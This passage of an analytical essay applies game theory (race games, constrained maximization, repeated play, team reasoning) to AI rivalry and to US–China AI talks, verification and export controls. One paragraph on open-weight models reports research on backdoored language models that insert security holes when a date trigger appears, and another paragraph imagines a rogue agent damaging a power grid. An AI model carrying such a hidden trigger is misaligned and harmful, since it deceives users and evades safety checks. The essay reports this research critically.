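- Between that value and (1 − g)α, the firms may either race or keep pace with safety research, depending on what each expects of the other.
- Above (1 − g)α, they can keep pace, and racing at full speed whatever happens is no longer an equilibrium.

Suppose α is 2, the risk is 0.6, and g is 0.5, so that safety research advances at half the speed of an all-out race. If β is 0.5, restraint is possible only when the risk is at least 0.75, so the firms race. If β is 1, the threshold falls to 0.5, so they can hold back. Cooperation is therefore easier when β is higher, that is, when a rival's progress hurts a firm more.

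Enmity has the opposite effect in *Racing to the Precipice*, where a team that loses more from a rival's success takes more risks. The results differ because the firms here can respond to each other. A firm that breaks away starts a race in which its rival's progress will cut into its profits. A larger β makes that race worse for both firms and gives them more reason not to start it. The deterrence that Zhao distrusts can therefore restrain selfish firms for as long as the threat remains.

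The two results are compatible, since β measures commercial damage rather than ill will, and restraint in the middle range still requires each firm to expect it of the other. But they suggest that reducing hostility would be most valuable when the race happens only once, or when a developer can win it before the others notice, because much more then depends on how badly each side minds losing. When rivals can see each other's progress and respond in time, the prospect of a damaging race may be enough to restrain them.

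Secrecy makes a race more dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh show that when firms can hide new models until release, a firm can build up a lead before its rival finds out. At intermediate levels of risk, restraint lasts only if the rival finds out soon enough. They suggest that firms could let outside evaluators follow their internal research, which would give each firm something more reliable than the other's friendly words.

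Most of these models have only two players. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models a race between two identical powers, lists the number of players among its limitations, since companies and smaller states may also take part. More competitors can make matters worse even if nobody becomes more hostile. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues showed this year that dividing an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed.

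*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* also separates the contest between developers from two other reasons to hurry: impatience and disregard for the harm a disaster would do to others. Less enmity would make the contest less fierce, but it would not make developers more patient or lead them to count the harm to outsiders. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model, for example, count only their own lost profits as losses from a disaster. Two companies on excellent terms could still agree to run a risk that falls mostly on people with no share in either.

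## What established theories of cooperation already provide

In several of these models, players who care only about themselves still show restraint, so it is reasonable to ask why Zhao needs a new kind of rationality. Walter Pfannkuche asked him this in Berlin. Pfannkuche thought that individual rationality could produce trust by itself, and he cited the philosophers J. L. Mackie and David Gauthier, who had explained how.

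### Pfannkuche's challenge

Mackie's *Ethics* (1977) describes two soldiers who hold neighbouring posts against an attack. If both stay, they will probably hold out until help comes. If both run, their chances are much worse. But each is safer running whatever the other does, so both run. They would be better off if someone chained them to their posts. Mackie thought a tradition of military honour could act as an invisible chain, and each soldier has a selfish reason to want it to bind them both.

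Gauthier's *Morals by agreement* (1986) starts from the same problem. When everyone directly pursues their own interest, they often end up with an outcome worse for all of them than some alternative. Gauthier's remedy is *constrained maximization*. A constrained maximizer cooperates with people she expects to cooperate, as long as this leaves her better off than if nobody did, and otherwise pursues her own interest directly. A *straightforward maximizer* chooses whatever benefits her most at the time. In the race game, two constrained maximizers who recognize each other get 3 each, and two straightforward maximizers get 1 each.

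Pfannkuche argued that people exclude straightforward maximizers from their deals, so individuals benefit from becoming trustworthy. According to Zhao and colleagues, he said that if this is right, a society could teach constrained maximization in its schools and organize itself on individual rationality alone.

### How visible a disposition has to be

All this depends on being able to tell the two types apart. In the race game, restraint always costs the developer that shows it 1 and gives its rival 3. Suppose that a share r of developers are constrained maximizers. Each recognizes another with probability p, and mistakes a straightforward maximizer for one of its own kind with probability q. Their average payoffs are then:

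- constrained maximizer: 1 + 2rp − (1 − r)q
- straightforward maximizer: 1 + 3rq

Constrained maximization has a higher expected payoff than cheating when p/q is more than 1 + 1/(2r), where p is the chance that constrained maximizers trust each other, q is the chance that they trust a cheat, and r is the share of developers who are constrained maximizers. If half the developers are constrained maximizers, they must be more than twice as likely to trust each other as to trust a cheat. If only a tenth are, they must be more than six times as likely. When there are just two developers, A and B, r is A's estimate of the chance that B is a constrained maximizer.

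People can't read each other's intentions perfectly, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) suggests that firms and countries may be easier to read than individuals, since they may have to deliberate in public before they act. This applies only partly to AI developers, which publish safety policies but train their models in private.

Franssen (1994) raises a more serious difficulty in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*. He argues that Gauthier's reasoning works only for a single actor who joins a population of rule-followers, because the newcomer can treat r as fixed. If everybody chooses a disposition at the same time, r depends on what they all choose, so the choice is another stag hunt. Suppose p is 0.8 and q is 0.2, so that constrained maximization is the better choice when r is above one sixth. If the developers all expect a lower r, they will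 all become straightforward maximizers, and their expectation will prove correct.

A has good reason to become a developer that restrains itself when B does, but it may not have good reason to follow through. Once B has committed itself to restraint, A can get 4 instead of 3 by racing. Gauthier held that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it, but that doesn't seem to follow. A reputation for taking revenge whatever the consequences can be useful, but actually taking ruinous revenge is still foolish. Mackie's invisible chain avoids this problem because a soldier cannot drop his sense of honour whenever it becomes inconvenient. A company's charter may work similarly, unless its directors can easily amend it.

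### Does Zhao's reply meet the challenge?

Zhao replied that individual rationality can at best divide 2 fairly, whereas relational rationality makes 1 + 1 = 3. He represented a winner taking everything as 2 + 0 = 2, but conceded that this seldom happens and that 1.8 + 0.2 = 2 would be more realistic. He claimed that the greatest advantage of relational rationality is that it excludes war and conflict, and with them the worst outcomes. He also said that full trust almost eliminates transaction costs, which are the costs of negotiating a deal and checking that people keep it.

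The sums compare the best case of relational rationality with the worst case of individual rationality. Constrained maximizers, whom Pfannkuche had asked about, also avoid mutual ruin and winner-takes-all outcomes when they recognize each other.

Trust saves money. Suppose checking on each other costs the two developers 0.5 each, so they get 2.5 with checks and 3 without. A developer that means to keep its word should do without checks if the probability p that its rival will keep its word too is more than five sixths, since its expected payoff without checks, 3p, is then more than 2.5. But the saving is the same whether the developers trust each other out of friendship or because each knows the other is a constrained maximizer.

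Zhao's most attractive example, villagers who helped one another build houses and bring in the harvest, supports Pfannkuche's argument as well as his own. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume told a similar story about two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart and who could each use the other's help. Whoever gets help first has no reason to return it. The other foresees this and so doesn't help, and both lose their harvests "for want of mutual confidence and security". Unlike these farmers, Zhao's villagers will need each other again next year. Hume added that people learn to do services for others without any real kindness, because they expect a service in return and further exchanges after that.

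Zhao's account of gifts goes a little further. He says a return gift may be larger or smaller than the first, because its purpose is to build a close relationship rather than complete a transaction. He cites the anthropologist David Graeber's *Debt*, which traces human institutions back to cycles of gifts. People who don't keep exact accounts save themselves work, and their relationship can survive a year in which one family has little to give. The more forgiving version of Tit for Tat also tolerates such lapses, though the strict version does not. Even generous villagers presumably stopped helping a neighbour who never helped in return.

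We would also expect these customs to decline as they have since the 1990s if they rested on mutual need. Many young people left for the cities and farmers could hire workers, so villagers had less to lose by falling out with their neighbours.

So saying that Zhao met the challenge seems too generous to me. Gauthier even has a rough rule for choosing between his two modes of reasoning, as the economist Robert Sugden explains in *On David Gauthier’s Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*. Ordinary maximizing is the default, and people should reason cooperatively when maximizing would lead to an outcome that is not Pareto optimal. In the race game maximizing leads to (1, 1), so A should look for cooperation, and should restrain itself if it has enough evidence that B will too. Zhao gives no such rule for cases in which his kinds of rationality conflict.

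### Repeated play

Constrained maximization is meant to work even when people meet only once. The conditions for cooperation are easier to state if they meet repeatedly. Suppose that A values a payoff in the next round at a fraction δ of the same payoff now. This *discount factor* reflects both A's impatience and the chance that there will be no next round. Suppose also that if either developer ever races, the other races in every later round.

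If A always restrains itself, it gets 3 in every round, which is worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. If it races, it gets 4 now and 1 in every later round, worth 4 + δ/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good when

3 ≥ 4(1 − δ) + δ,

which means that δ must be at least 1/3. With these payoffs Tit for Tat needs the same discount factor, although its punishment can end. One third is not much to ask. A contest with an even chance of ending after each round would meet the condition, if the players were otherwise patient.

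Secrecy makes cooperation harder to sustain. If B takes n rounds to notice that A is racing, A collects 4 in each of those rounds, and the condition for cooperation becomes δⁿ ≥ 1/3. If each round lasts a month and δ is 0.9, the threat of retaliation still deters A from racing when B needs 10 months to notice, but not when B needs 11.

Cooperation is even harder to sustain when both sides know which round is the last. They will race in that round, since nobody can punish them afterwards. They then have nothing to lose by racing in the round before, and so on back to the start. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same reasoning applies if they know only that, from some round onwards, the chance of continuing will be too low to deter anyone. A race towards decisive AI could be like this if both sides could see the end coming. In experiments, however, people who know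 how long a game will last usually cooperate until the last few rounds, so the argument assumes more foresight, and more certainty about the other side's foresight, than people seem to have.

In his Berggruen Institute essay, Zhao relies on repeated play when he warns of retaliation that nobody could bear. Other relational theorists rely on it more openly. Shih and Huang argue in *The Balance of Relationship* that states seek stable, reciprocal relationships to avoid uncertainty. If a relationship may be in danger, a state compromises, hoping that the other side will restrain itself too. If the other side threatens it directly, the state withdraws its own restraint so that the two can break off a bad relationship and start again. In less direct cases, it combines concessions in one area with punishment in another. Shih and Huang insist that this system is rational and not pacifist. It resembles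 a forgiving version of Tit for Tat, which suggests that a relational theory has to make cooperation conditional once it covers how to respond to a rival who misbehaves.

### Agreements, commitments and payments

Rivals who will not meet again can make an agreement that a third party enforces. Whether it works depends on how well inspectors can tell racing from restraint. If they catch a racer with probability s and wrongly accuse a restrained developer with probability f, a fine of F makes restraint the better choice when (s − f)F is more than 1. For example, the fine must be above 2 if inspectors catch 60 per cent of racers and wrongly accuse 10 per cent of restrained developers, and no fine is large enough if they accuse both groups equally often.

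The two developers can also try to make their choices depend on each other, which is close to Zhao's relational imperative, "p if and only if q". But if each promises to do whatever the other does, they keep their promises whether both restrain themselves or both race. Nigel Howard, one of the first to study conditional strategies systematically, found a combination that leads both to restrain themselves. The first developer copies the second, and the second restrains itself only if it sees that the first is copying.

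The philosopher Peter Danielson turned such strategies into computer programs that could read one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that two types did well. Both cooperated with their own kind and defected against programs that always defected. Against a program that always cooperated, a version of constrained maximization also cooperated, which would earn it 3 in the race game, while "reciprocal cooperation" defected, which would earn it 4. Zhao would surely prefer the first type, but the second serves self-interest better if many programs always cooperate. Both types require that each side can see the other's commitment and that neither can withdraw it.

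Side payments are simpler. Suppose each developer promises to pay the other x for showing restraint. A developer that races gains 1 but forgoes x, so restraint is dominant when x is more than 1. If both show restraint, the payments cancel out and each keeps 3. Unlike a payoff linkage, which shares everything a developer earns, side payments reward only restraint and do not discourage useful work. But someone must be able to verify the restraint itself.

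Payments also tempt developers to make threats. A developer that never meant to race can announce that it will race and wait for an offer. In 2005 the economists Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie showed that players who can make binding offers before a game do not always reach an efficient outcome, even when everyone is fully informed and the contracts cost nothing. Players can use their offers to steer the game in their own favour as well as to encourage cooperation.

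### Caring about the other side's payoff

Economists do not have to assume that people are selfish. In 1999 Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a formula for people who dislike inequality. If A gets x and B gets y, A values the outcome at

x − α × (how far A is behind) − β × (how far A is ahead),

where α is usually at least as large as β. Grieco's states, by contrast, enjoy being ahead, which amounts to a negative β.

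Suppose the numbers in the race game are money. If B holds back, A values racing at 4 − 4β, so A does better to hold back too when β is more than 1/4. If B races, A still prefers to race, because holding back would leave it with less money and envious of B. With β above 1/4, the game is therefore a stag hunt, in which A should hold back if its confidence that B will do the same is above (1 + 4α)/(4α + 4β).

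From earlier experiments, Fehr and Schmidt suggested that about 40 per cent of people have a β of 0.6 and that the rest have 0.25 or less. Most of the first group have an α of 1 and would need to be 78 per cent sure that the other player would show restraint before showing it themselves. If they are playing with a stranger and know these proportions, they can be at most 40 per cent sure, so they race. Many people may therefore race against each other even though they would be willing to return restraint.

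Fehr and Schmidt's idea is much the same as Zhao's 1 + 1 = 3, where people value a good relationship in itself. Their version is easier to test because experimenters can estimate its two parameters.

### "What should we do?"

Sugden gives an example in which complete agreement about goals does not settle what each person should do. A footballer, A, is about to lose the ball and must pass it to a teammate, B. If both go left, they have a 10 per cent chance of scoring. If both go right, the chance is 11 per cent, and if they go different ways it is nil. They have no time to talk. They should obviously both go right, but suppose the coach tells them so the day before and A asks why. Right is better for A only if B goes right, and B needs a reason to go right just as A does. If each asks "What should I do, given what I expect of the other?", the coach has no decisive answer.

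He does have one if they ask "What should we do?" This idea goes back to the philosopher David Hodgson, and Michael Bacharach and Sugden developed it into theories of *team reasoning*. A team reasoner works out which combination of choices is best for the group, then does her part in it. In the race game she would choose restraint.

Bacharach and Sugden differ on how a team reasoner should act when others may not reason as a team. Bacharach's team reasoner allows for the chance that others will not play their part, but still does what is best for the group. If she wants the highest total payoff, she will restrain herself even when she expects the other side to race. Sugden's more cautious version looks for benefits to each member and requires some assurance that the others are reasoning as a team. Sugden sees constrained maximization as a pragmatic, contractual form of team reasoning, because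 constrained maximizers also look for a combination of choices that is good for both sides and carry out their share.

The footballers example would have given Zhao a better answer to Pfannkuche than his calculations did, because it shows a problem that individual rationality cannot solve even when nobody has a motive to cheat. Gauthier had tried to solve it with the principle that players should choose the equilibrium that is best for everyone, if there is one. Sugden objects that this principle prescribes what the players should do as a group, and that individual reasoning cannot produce it. Zhao could have said that relational rationality starts from "we", but team reasoning already offers most of what he would then need and describes the reasoning more exactly.

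The table sets these theories beside the parts of Zhao's that they reproduce.

| Theory or device | When it works in the race game | What it reproduces in Zhao |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained maximization | p/q is above 1 + 1/(2r) | Trust between rivals |
| Repeated play | δ is at least 1/3 | Fear of retaliation; help with the harvest |
| Verified agreement | (s − f)F is above 1 | A world constitution with enforcement |
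| Conditional commitment | Each side can see the other's, and neither can withdraw | "Mutual" reduction of hostility; "if and only if" |
| Side payments | Each side offers more than 1 for the other's restraint | Gains for every party |
| Dislike of inequality | β is above 1/4 and confidence is high enough | 1 + 1 = 3 |
| Team reasoning | Both sides ask what "we" should do | Thinking from the point of view of the whole |

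John Roemer's Kantian equilibrium could fill another row, beside the imitation test.

### An order of priorities and a test for deals

The main thing the table leaves out is Zhao's order of priorities. In repeated play, patient rivals can sustain restraint, but they are not guaranteed to, because racing in every round is still an equilibrium whatever the discount factor. The players need some way of settling on the better equilibrium.

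In the 1950s, Thomas Schelling found that people often solve such problems by choosing whatever stands out. Gauthier gives the example of two friends in 1910 who have agreed to meet off the London train, then realize that trains from Leicester reach two stations at the same minute. They can both choose St Pancras because more passengers use that line, even though neither cares which station they meet at. A well-known rule that rivals deal with mutual harm first might work in the same way, as long as both sides saw it as the obvious place to start, whether or not it was a deep truth about existence. They may not see it that way if one of them regards it as the other's slogan.

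Confucian improvement adds less than it seems to. Suppose B always restrains itself and A races in every second round. A's payoff averages 3.5 per round and B's averages 1.5. Patient players can sustain this arrangement because both get more than the 1 they would get from mutual racing if it broke down. Zhao's standard also allows it if we measure from mutual racing, since both have gained.

Gauthier's theory of bargaining is more demanding because it requires that nobody start bargaining with an advantage gained by making others worse off. An agreement that rests on past coercion is unlikely to last once the coercion ends. In his example, masters offer to stop using force if their slaves will go on serving them willingly. Both sides would gain, but once the force is gone, the former slaves see no reason to keep serving.

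Gauthier also has a rule for dividing gains. Each party's concession is the share of its greatest possible gain that it gives up, and the parties choose the deal that makes the largest concession as small as possible. Suppose A and B start from (3, 3) and must choose between (9, 3.1) and (4, 4). B gives up 90 per cent of its greatest possible gain under the first deal, and A gives up 83 per cent under the second. Gauthier's rule therefore selects (4, 4), though only narrowly. Rational people may not all accept this rule, but it decides a case that Confucian improvement does not settle.

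### Do relationships change what people want?

Zhao's remaining claim is that relationships shape people's interests, so a theory that takes interests as given starts from a mistaken assumption. Experiments can test part of this claim.

In 2004 Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross reported a study in which Stanford students played seven rounds of a prisoner's dilemma for money. Advisers in the students' halls of residence had picked them as the most or least likely to cooperate. The experimenters called the game the "Community Game" for some students and the "Wall Street Game" for others, and kept everything else the same. In the first round about two thirds cooperated in the Community Game and about one third in the Wall Street Game. The advisers' judgements were almost no help in predicting who would cooperate. A second study, with trainee pilots in Israel, also found that the game's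 name had a large effect.

In 2012, Tore Ellingsen and colleagues used a "Community Game" and a "Stock Market Game" to test whether a friendly name changes what players want. The friendlier name again produced more cooperation, but the difference disappeared when only one of the two players could choose or when they moved one after the other. If the name had made people want to cooperate, it should have done so in these versions too, so the researchers concluded that names mostly change what people expect of each other.

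In a true race game, what a player expects the other to do makes no difference. It does matter to people who prefer to return cooperation, such as those with a high β, because for them the game is already a stag hunt. Calling it a Community Game gives these people reason to think the other player will probably cooperate. A developer that really preferred a payoff of 4 to one of 3 would ignore the name, or welcome it as a sign that its rival was about to hold back.

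A name heard for a few minutes is admittedly a weak substitute for a relationship. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, real twins cooperate more than strangers do. This fits Zhao's view better, but twins also have a long future together, so the theory of repeated games would predict the same result.

Other experimenters have used *priming*, which means reminding people of an idea to see whether it changes their behavior. In 2005 Rosanna Wong and Ying-yi Hong showed Hong Kong students either Chinese or American cultural symbols before a prisoner's dilemma. Those who had seen the Chinese symbols cooperated more with their friends, but cooperation with strangers was low in both groups. Zhao finds the same weakness in traditional Confucian ethics, where concern for others fades before it reaches strangers.

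In a 2014 study, Elaine Liu, Juanjuan Meng and Joseph Tao-yi Wang reminded people in Taiwan and mainland China of Confucianism itself. The Taiwanese tended to become more trustworthy when another player entrusted them with money. The mainland Chinese became more impatient and more willing to take risks, although Zhao expects relational rationality to make people much more cautious. The same reminder can evidently mean different things to people with different histories. Many well-known priming results have also failed to replicate, so neither study is strong evidence.

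AI agents allow cleaner experiments, since a researcher can give thousands of copies the same instructions. But their training data includes accounts of human experiments, so they may behave as subjects are expected to. In 2025 Yuxuan Li and Hirokazu Shirado gave language models 100 points to keep or to put into a shared pool, which the experimenters doubled and divided equally. OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed 96 per cent of the time, while o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, contributed only 20 per cent. Prompts that asked a model to reflect on its decision, as if deliberating morally, reduced cooperation by 58 per cent. Both models are now out of date, but the result is a reason not to assume that more reasoning will lead an agent to Zhao's conclusion.

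Gerrit Großmann and colleagues tested the effect of stories instead, also in 2025. Their agents read stories that emphasized teamwork to different degrees, then played several rounds of a game in which each could contribute to a common fund or spend selfishly. When all the agents read the same cooperative story, they cooperated better and each benefited. When they read different stories, the agents primed for self-interest did best.

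## Reducing harm and sharing gains between the United States and China

In the experiments with renamed games, friendly words worked mainly by changing what players expected of each other. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping exchanged many friendly words in 2026, when they met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes hand-holding and a brief hug at the third meeting, where Trump told Xi that with the two of them in charge "we are never going to have a problem". Three days before that meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips.

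Zhao defines relational rationality sometimes in terms of hostility and sometimes in terms of harm. In Shenzhen the leaders showed little hostility, but their governments were still trying to hold each other back. The agreements the two countries have made about AI, or might make, are a better test of their relationship than how the leaders behaved in Shenzhen.

### Where the talks stand

So far the United States and China have agreed to talk about AI, but not to limit what anyone may build. During Xi's September visit they announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the American one refers to "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before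 the first AI crisis*, note that the Washington summit itself ended without a formal AI agreement.

On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. The next round of the dialogue was due in November, and on the 24th Caixin, a Chinese business magazine, still described it as scheduled. In Shenzhen, Trump spoke against global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi asked for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The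 two leaders expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

The table compares four kinds of arrangement, some agreed and some only proposed.

| Arrangement | Does it put mutual harm first? | Do both sides gain? | What could one side win by cheating? | Would the other notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes | Very little | Probably not |
| Incident alerts | Yes | Yes, if both have accidents | Secrecy | Only if the accident is visible |
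| Verified limits on development | Yes | Only if both fear the technology enough | Perhaps a lasting lead | Partly |
| Shared models, computing power and training | No | Often, but unequally | Influence or hidden access | Partly |

### Human control of nuclear weapons

In November 2024 Xi met Joe Biden, then the US president, in Lima. They affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but set up no way to check that either side was doing so.

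A mutual promise not to build machines that can launch missiles on their own is the arrangement that best fits relational rationality. A mistaken launch would be a disaster for both countries, and neither gives up much by making the promise. A government might still be tempted to build such a machine, mainly because it fears a surprise attack that kills its leaders and wants a system that could retaliate without them. The Soviet Union built a system for this purpose, Perimeter, in the 1980s, though it seems to have left the last step to officers in a bunker.

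A rival could hardly detect a breach, because satellites can photograph a missile silo but not the software that controls it. A government that meant to keep its promise could still gradually fail to, since an officer with four minutes to judge a computer's recommendation may simply approve it.

Suppose that each side gets 3 if both keep people in charge and 1 if both automate, and that a side that automates alone gets 2 while the other gets 0. This is the race game with the lone racer's payoff cut from 4 to 2, so each side should keep people in charge if it is more than 50 per cent sure that the other will. A joint statement is weak evidence that the other will, for a reason Robert Aumann identified in 1990. With these payoffs, each side wants the other to keep people in charge whatever it does itself (3 is better than 0, and 2 is better than 1), so a government that secretly planned to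 automate would sign the same statement. Both governments' cause to fear their own machines' mistakes is a better reason for confidence.

The two governments held one round of official AI talks, in Geneva in May 2024, and did not hold another before Biden left office. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent announced a broader agreement that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing its scope first as "any military decisions" and then as "major military actions". The difference matters because navies have for decades used guns that can fire at incoming missiles without a person approving each shot, and the first version would forbid them.

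Cheating is also more tempting here than with nuclear weapons. A drone that does not wait for its operator can react faster and keep fighting when the enemy jams its radio link. A software change may be enough to let the same drone fly with or without human approval, so a rival could not tell which version it was facing. The broader promise is therefore closer to the race game than the nuclear promise is, and the trust that supports the nuclear promise may not be enough to support the broader one.

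### Incident alerts

*Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes the incident channel as a way to report AI incidents that threaten national security. The channel puts reducing harm first, but an alert often helps the country that receives it more than the one that sends it.

Suppose that each country has one serious accident. Reporting it lowers the sender's payoff by 1, because the report is embarrassing and reveals something about the sender's models, and raises the receiver's payoff by 3. Each country gets 2 if both report and 0 if neither does. If only one reports, it loses 1 and the silent country gets 3. These are the payoffs of the race game with 1 subtracted from each, so silence is the dominant strategy.

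Both countries still gain from a system in which everyone reports, even if one is more careless, as long as it has fewer than three times as many accidents as the other. If the United States has x accidents and China has y, the United States gains 3y − x and China gains 3x − y. If one country has more than three times as many accidents as the other, it loses by taking part, and the system is no longer a Confucian improvement.

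Sometimes the sender also benefits from an alert. If an American AI agent got out of control and damaged a Chinese power grid, officials in Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack. Suppose retaliation would lower the United States' payoff by 10, reporting the accident would lower it by 1, and a prompt report would prevent retaliation. The United States then gains from reporting if there is more than a 10 per cent chance that China would otherwise trace the damage and retaliate. So the channel should work well only for accidents that the other side would notice anyway.

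The Chernobyl disaster followed this pattern. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government announced the accident only on the 28th, after a Swedish nuclear power station detected the radiation. Five months later, governments adopted a convention on giving early notice of nuclear accidents. An AI accident may be harder for other countries to detect.

Qi Haotian, an international relations scholar at Peking University, sorts the AI risks between the two countries by level and visibility. The calculation above suggests that this emphasis on visibility is right. A hotline may be enough for a grave accident that both countries can see, but one that only the country responsible can see requires outside evaluators or some reward for disclosure. Repeated interaction would encourage honesty only if each country eventually found out about accidents the other had concealed.

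The missing details give both sides room to cheat. Until they agree on what counts as serious, a country that has kept quiet can say it considered the incident minor. Either country could also send a false alarm to see how the other reacts. A channel is also useless if nobody answers, as when China's defence ministry declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. Kelly and colleagues want the two capitals to talk regularly before the first AI crisis, which seems sensible and likely to take little effort. Operators in Washington and Moscow used to send test messages over their hotline every hour. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communications.

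### Verified limits on dangerous development

Neither government has proposed a binding limit on what developers may build. The closest official plan is the exchange of testing methods that Bessent described. Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin, proposes that the two sides also discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

Exchanging safety methods is easy to defend by Zhao's standard. Cai Cuihong, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, argued in 2025 that safety work in one country also benefits the other. If China makes its models more transparent and easier to control, the United States has less reason to panic about them, and mutual suspicion grows more slowly. The argument applies better to methods for controlling a model than to tests for dangerous abilities, because a good test of whether a model can help build a weapon may contain instructions useful to people who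 want to build one.

Real limits would do most to reduce mutual harm but would also be the hardest to agree on. The leading country gains from a ban only if it thinks the danger is great enough, and Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Cheating could also bring a far bigger gain than under either of the first two arrangements, perhaps even a lead the other side could never close.

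Cai is pessimistic about checking compliance. During the Cold War, each side could use satellites and treaty inspections to count the other's warheads and missiles. Nobody can count an AI model's abilities like this, and even its makers may not know all of them. But training the largest models takes huge data centres, whose buildings and power supplies are hard to hide. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips should occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. Inspectors could then examine a sample of the chips and compare the snapshots with the developer's account of its training.

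Inspectors would be less likely to catch short training runs than long ones. Suppose a country has 100 large data centres and inspectors visit 20 of them, chosen at random, every three months. They would have a 59 per cent chance of detecting a forbidden run that occupies one centre for a year, but only a 20 per cent chance if the run takes three months. As chips and training methods improve, forbidden runs can become shorter, and inspectors would have to work faster to catch them. They would also have to know about all 100 centres.

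Such a scheme needs a reliable register of chips, which would be easier to compile if most of the world's AI chips came from a few companies that cooperated with both governments. American restrictions give China a strong reason to make its own chips, so although they are meant to slow China down, they may also make a later agreement with it harder to verify.

### Open models, rented chips and a world organization

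Proposals to share the benefits of AI reverse Zhao's order of priorities, because they begin with gains instead of harms. In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, likely to be based in Shanghai. China presented it again a year later, along with its offer of training places. If poorer countries get training and useful systems while China gets influence and customers, all of them gain.

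The United States might disagree. If it stays out of the organization, as Trump's dislike of global rules suggests it will, it gains little while China's influence grows. An open invitation would satisfy Zhao's demand for a system without outsiders, but it cannot link the two rivals' gains if one of them declines.

Anyone can download open-weight models, so they are available to an opponent whether or not it joins any agreement. American start-ups and universities can use a free Chinese model, while American companies that sell access to their own models lose customers. Whether the United States gains depends on whose gains we count. Zhao's formula requires every party to improve, but he does not say whether the parties here are the two governments, their companies or their 1.7 billion people. Hardly any policy could meet this requirement if the parties are individuals.

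Cheating is harder to define when one side is giving something away. A developer can keep its best model for itself while earning praise for openness, or it can release a model with a hidden flaw. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior, so a user who has a model's weights may still not find out what it does. A developer also cannot take back a model once it is released, and both countries may suffer if criminals learn to use it for cyberattacks.

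Access to computing power is easier to withdraw, provided the owner rents out the chips instead of selling them. Suppose a Chinese company pays 2 a month for computing power that is worth 3 to it and costs the American owner 1 to supply. Each gains 1 a month. If a single forbidden use would gain the company 5 but end the lease, the company does better to keep to the terms as long as it expects the lease to last more than five further months. The owner needs a way to detect forbidden uses, and the tenant has to accept that the owner can cut it off. Even so, this is one of the few arrangements that would give both sides a continuing reason to keep to the terms, but Washington has been closing it down. AsiaOne reports that the Commerce Department's new rules cover overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent chips, and that Bessent expects remote access to end up "curtailed".

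### Export controls on both sides

When the United States began its broad controls on advanced chips in October 2022, the Commerce Department said China was using such technology to modernize its military and abuse human rights. Bessent gave another reason in November 2026, saying that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He added that the United States wants to "de-risk" rather than separate the two economies.

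China published its own draft export restrictions in October 2026, covering 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) reports that the list includes some models, agents and computing clusters. Companies would need permission to deploy a restricted model abroad, but foreigners could still use one through a website or an app. Technology that is already public would be exempt. The commerce ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse, among other aims, and that most AI technology could still be exported freely. Until the final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

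Both sets of controls fail the Confucian test if we measure from free trade, because each government hopes to protect itself by denying the other something useful. If we measure from a world without trade, a refusal to sell takes nothing away, so a government that imposes controls will naturally prefer that baseline. The American controls also do badly on Zhao's imitation test. China has now copied them in a milder form, and if both sides keep tightening their controls, both will lose trade they want.

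Relational rationality gives a less clear verdict, because both governments say they are preventing harm. The principle supports keeping a model that could help design a biological weapon away from careless buyers. We can use Zhao's idea of exclusive interest to ask whether a government would accept a different measure that prevented the same harm but did less to preserve its lead, such as renting chips to Chinese hospitals under supervision. If it would not, the lead is probably part of what it is protecting. But Bessent regards the lead itself as a safety measure. For people who believe this, putting safety first means staying ahead, so the principle no longer restrains them.

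In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government. The buyers would get better chips than they could make at home, and Nvidia and the government would get money, so in material terms the deal looked like a Confucian improvement. Yet Bessent said in November 2026 that few orders were coming from China, which was trying to build its own chip industry. Here the follower seems reluctant to buy, whereas the usual worry about relative gains is that the leader will refuse to sell. If China fears that the United States may cut off its supply, it has good reason to turn down chips that would help it today.

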